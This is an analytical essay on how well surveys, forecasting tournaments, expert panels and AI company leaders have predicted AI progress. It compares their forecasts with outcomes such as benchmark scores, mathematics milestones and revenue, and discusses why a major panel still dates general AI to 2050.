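The date for all tasks moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys.

The respondents may not be typical of the field. In the latest round, AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% replied. The researchers think staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list.

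A bigger problem is that the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, since jobs consist of tasks, yet respondents in 2023 put the two about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons and other particular workers before answering the question about all occupations, which may have made them more cautious. Some may also have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told not to.

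Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half of the respondents when the chance of machines doing all tasks would reach 50%, and the median answer was in 20 years. It asked the other half how likely this was within fixed periods, and the median answers were 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. So the same group of researchers seems to expect such machines in 2043 or in 2063, depending on the form of the question.

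Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations. In the combined results, the median respondent gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Respondents disagreed a lot, with the middle half giving chances from 1% to 60% for 2048. Adamczewski also found that people had reported the date for tasks far more widely than the later date for occupations.

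The year 2042 is the earliest of several survey answers about when researchers expect human-level machines. Many respondents probably had no settled view before the survey. Changes between rounds that used the same wording are more informative than any single date. Since 2022, the forecast dates by which machines could do all tasks or all occupations have moved earlier in every round, although the dates for 11 of 32 narrower tasks moved later between 2022 and 2023.

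### How the milestones turned out

Nobody can check a forecast for 2042 yet, but the surveys also covered smaller milestones. The blogger Scott Alexander scored 32 of them in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. The 2016 respondents did very well. By his count, six milestones came earlier than their median date and six later. They had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and it did. The only result outside their 90% intervals was that AI had still not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

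The 2022 respondents, most of them new, did much worse on the same list. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected and none came later. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, reached five milestones that the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. They also gave future dates for things that had already happened. For example, they expected an AI system to beat top professional poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019.

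The count of nine early and none late is a little unfair, because Alexander made it in 2023 and the earliest median date on the 2022 list was 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet. The size of the errors is harder to excuse. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Well-calibrated forecasters should have about three such surprises across all 32 milestones, however long one waits.

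Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded right. "About six years" suggests that a problem is hard but not hopeless, whether the survey is in 2016 or 2022. If everyone had answered this way, every predicted date would have moved six years later between the two surveys. The median shift was three years, so this habit may explain about half of the results.

The 2016 forecasts also look worse now than they did in 2023. They were good for tasks that were five or ten years away, but about forty years too late for one of the hardest, proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. The 2016 respondents expected AI to do this in 2066, the 2022 respondents in 2037, and the 2023 respondents in about 2045, but AI was doing it by 2026.

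### The tournament of 2022

Superforecasters have a better general forecasting record than AI researchers, so they might also do better on AI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

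Four of the results concerned AI. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). The fourth was AI's gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school pupils. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
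|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures one in 500. They were not independent, because better language models raised every score at once. But the chance of all four happening cannot be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%. The experts were also surprised, but less so.

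The tournament also covered climate technology, and there the superforecasters expected too much, so they were not too sceptical about technology in general. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts forecast 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper than it was.

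The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and carbon capture. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Their better results on AI may therefore be partly due to specialists' enthusiasm for their own subject, as well as their knowledge.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in neither group beat two very simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules had some advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still did not beat extending the trend.

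AI may also be harder to forecast than most subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession on both sets, but by a smaller margin on the AI questions. The AI questions may simply have been more difficult.

### One year ahead

Forecasters did better when they looked only a year ahead and knew the trends. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. They were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year. Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and the last column shows how often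 it did.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
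| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median benchmark forecasts were mostly close to the actual results, except on Cybench. This was partly good timing, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts for that benchmark were about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it.

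The ranges were about right too, at least for the benchmarks. But an earlier exercise suggested that people are much too sure of themselves. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and had them answer each with a range they were 90% sure of. One question was how AI would rank among the entrants in a programming contest. Carlini knew before the result that at most half of the readers would be right, because no single value lay inside more than half of their ranges. If the readers had been well calibrated, 90% of the ranges would contain the answer. He saw the same pattern throughout, both among people who expected general AI soon and among those who expected nothing useful.

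Both findings can be true. The AI Digest's respondents forecast one year ahead on benchmarks with a recent history of scores, while Carlini's forecast two to five years ahead, and many of his questions had no such history. The 58% in the table fits this explanation, since forecasters had much less information about revenue than about test scores.

Accurate forecasts of AI progress over the next year don't show that someone is right about when general AI will arrive. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected this later. In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-run risks. Epoch AI points to two forecasters, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive, mainly because they disagree about how much benchmarks matter. Two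 people who disagree in this way could make identical forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, so the results wouldn't show which of them was right about general AI.

### A Millennium problem, 28 years early

The largest recorded forecasting error concerns mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and by 2024 mathematicians had solved only one. According to Todd, the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a long-standing problem of this kind. OpenAI's systems solved another of the seven in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, with a computer-checked proof. The problem was whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down by producing infinite speeds.

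The median of 2054 was odd even at the time, because the same survey gave 2042 for machines that could do every task, including mathematics, better than people. A machine could in principle surpass every mathematician and still need years to solve a Millennium problem, but 12 years is a long time to allow for that. More likely, the respondents thought about each question separately and gave very hard mathematics an especially distant date. The median had also moved in the wrong direction, from 2050 in the 2023 survey.

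People who followed AI much more closely were surprised too. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose dates for general AI appeared earlier. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, but only a 10% chance for 2027. Todd, a panel member who expected faster progress than most of the others, had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%.

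Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, and the gap turned out to be small. He also misread the curves. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, someone who thinks in percentage points expects 6% and then 8%, but a score that doubles each year will reach 8% and then 16%. On FrontierMath, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and the best system had reached 94% by September.

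A few people did expect something like this. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the advance in mathematics in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but so many people make public predictions about AI that somebody was likely to be right about mathematics. We would need a longer record of his predictions to tell whether he saw something others missed.

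### Company leaders

Todd found that the heads of AI companies forecast better than almost anyone over the 18 months to October 2026, even though they have the most obvious motive to exaggerate. He judges that they were a little too optimistic. Someone who assumed that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, did about as well. In it, AI takes over AI research within a few years, and progress then becomes extremely fast. Many readers thought this timeline absurdly short. The group estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, so a development it places two years after publication would take between 27 and 34 months. Its revenue forecast was too low. The scenario's largest AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September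 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows a much less flattering record. By September 2026 its editors had settled five famous predictions and counted four as misses. The misses were Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and one by Geoffrey Hinton about radiologists. The only hit was the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

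Part of the conflict comes from the scoring. If someone predicts an event for December and it happens in June, the editors record a miss, just as they would if it never happened. Todd's method gives credit for being nearly right. Amodei's forecast was wrong for 2025, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so the error is small for those companies and larger for programmers elsewhere. Musk's forecast can't be defended in this way, since the strongest systems at the end of 2025 were still worse than many people at many kinds of work.

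The choice of predictions matters too. The site's editors collect the loudest predictions, which tend to be surprising and therefore wrong more often. Todd chose his own set and gave a lot of space to questions he had answered himself. Neither set is a random sample of what company leaders have said. The leaders' record is reasonable evidence that they are not inventing their short-term forecasts, but anyone who always predicts fast progress would have looked accurate over 18 months of fast progress.

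### Radiologists, output and jobs

In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

The prediction combined a claim about what programs could do with a claim about radiologists' work. Even if a program reads scans better than a person, a radiologist also examines patients, performs procedures, advises other doctors and takes responsibility for the result. Suppose, for illustration, that reading scans takes 40% of her time and a program takes over all of it. She can then handle 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as many patients. If scans become cheaper and doctors order 1.7 times as many, hospitals will need as many radiologists as before. A machine could therefore do the best-known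 part of a job perfectly without reducing the number of people who do that job.

Altman's forecast about agents had a similar weakness. Agents existed in 2025, but firms had to learn how to use them, check their work and decide which tasks to stop paying people to do.

It is tempting to conclude that people underestimate what AI can do and overestimate what it will do to society. The scored forecasts support the first half much better than the second:

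- Money: the AI Digest's respondents expected about half the revenue that AI companies had at the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026, and they had reached $100 billion by July.
- Use: most members of the LEAP panel expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.
- Public concern: the AI Digest's respondents expected about three times as many Americans to name technology as the country's main problem as actually did.
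- Output and employment: most forecasters expected no large effects by now, and Todd reports that there have been none.

Forecasters underestimated revenue and use, overestimated public concern, and were about right on the economy as a whole. Overestimates of the effects on jobs came mainly from individuals making bold public statements, like Hinton.

AI revenue can grow enormously without noticeably changing national output. The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so even if American customers had paid the whole $100 billion, that would be about a third of one percent of output. AI could save its users several times what they pay for it, and economists would still struggle to detect the effect.

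Economists and forecasters expect this to change slowly. A 2026 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about growth under different rates of AI progress. Klement summarises the answers in *How fast is AI going to develop?* With moderate progress, respondents expected AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to growth over the next five years. With rapid progress, they expected substantially more, but only the AI specialists thought growth would exceed 4%. It is too early to check these forecasts, but they could turn out too low, as the revenue forecasts did.

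### Why the panel still said 2050

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the LEAP panel gave a median date of 2050 for general AI, and the superforecasters on the panel gave 2047. So many earlier forecasts had underestimated the pace of progress that readers may fairly ask why the panel still expected to wait more than 20 years.

The institute's strict definition is part of the answer. A system that beats nearly every lawyer, programmer and accountant but not the best social workers does not count as general AI. More than half of the panel must also agree that general AI exists, and a panellist who expects a qualifying system in 2040 may think her colleagues will take several more years to accept it.

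The date is also conditional on general AI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Forecasting Research Institute figures for the rest of the range make it possible to work out approximate probabilities without the condition:

| By | If it arrives before 2100 | Without that condition (× 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

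The chance then reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years later than the headline date. The calculation is rough because it treats the medians of separate questions as one person's view. It also shows that the experts gave a one-in-five chance of an early arrival, within the next 13 years.

The experts expected AI to be very important in the meantime. On a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, the average expert gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter as much as electricity, another 24% that it would matter as much as agriculture, and another 11% that it would matter as much as the rise of humans. Someone can believe all this and still doubt that AI will surpass the best people in every office job by 2050.

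But the definition doesn't explain the panel's errors on narrower questions. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost as soon as the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted. The score is imprecise because the set had only 15 problems, of which the model solved five.

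The same thing happened in the spring. The experts on the panel gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated that length at 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. The experts also expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030. If METR's trend continues, it will reach them in the first months of 2027.

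If the experts consistently expected progress at half its true speed, their 24-year wait for general AI would shrink to 12 years, moving the date to 2038. But this assumes that the remaining work is like the work they misjudged. They underestimated progress in programming and mathematics, while the date for general AI depends on whichever desk job is hardest to automate. An expert could admit every error so far and keep a late date because of that last job. She should still assign a higher probability than she did to general AI arriving in the next ten years, because her errors show that her sense of what is hard for machines is unreliable.

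### Since the spring

The Forecasting Research Institute has published two later rounds: *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers May and June, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers June and July. Neither gives a new date for general AI, so the panel's forecast of 2050 predates AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem and METR's findings of November. In the second round, the median expert expected growth in rich countries to reach 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades.

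*Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, says that many other forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, have since moved their dates earlier, after METR's report. He puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research during 2027 at somewhat under one half, and thinks some people are now overreacting. He also complains that the forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because the companies had already been describing much of what METR found.

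The news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October. According to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said that general AI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. So about two-thirds expected it by 2031. Yet 52% also said that it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them must expect the breakthrough soon. The AAAI survey of 2025 also found doubts about current methods.

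These researchers were given a definition that is much easier to meet than the LEAP panel's, namely a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample is also small, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. The result suggests that opinion has moved since the spring, but the change of definition makes it impossible to say how far.

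### What could settle it by 2030

Some existing forecasts can be scored in 2030. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that general AI exists. If he does, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, both very poor. If he doesn't, both scores will be below 0.01 and will hardly distinguish the two groups. The outcome will also depend on what Bostrom means by general AI.

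The LEAP panel considered a broader scenario of rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave this scenario 23% and a slow scenario, in which AI is only a useful assistant, 28%. A reader objects that this misreports what the panel answered, so the percentages may not mean what they seem to. The rapid scenario is still a useful test because it includes work that computers cannot grade.

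Results of several kinds would help to decide between people who expect general AI around 2030 and people who expect it around 2050:

| Evidence at the end of 2030 | Favours the early date | Favours the late date |
|---|---|---|
| Range of work | AI outperforms top professionals in most desk jobs | It does so mainly in programming, mathematics and similar work |
| Learning | An AI system gets better at one job for months, as a new employee does | It still depends on notes and retraining |
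| Use | AI assists with far more than 18% of US working hours, the panel's median forecast | It assists with about 18% or less |
| Growth in rich countries | Well above 2% a year | About 2% a year |

The first two rows matter most, because general AI is defined by the work it can do. Use and growth could lag for years while firms reorganise, so low figures there would be only weak evidence against the early date. High figures would be strong evidence for it, because growth seems unlikely to double if AI is good at only a few kinds of work.

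A mixed result is quite possible. AI might outperform top professionals in 60% of desk jobs by 2030 but learn slowly in all of them. General AI would then not exist under the panel's definition, but would have existed for years under the October survey's. To avoid another argument about definitions, forecasters could estimate now how many occupations AI will outperform top professionals in by the end of each year. Someone who expects general AI in 2030 should predict a steep rise in that number by 2028, so she could find out by then if she was wrong.
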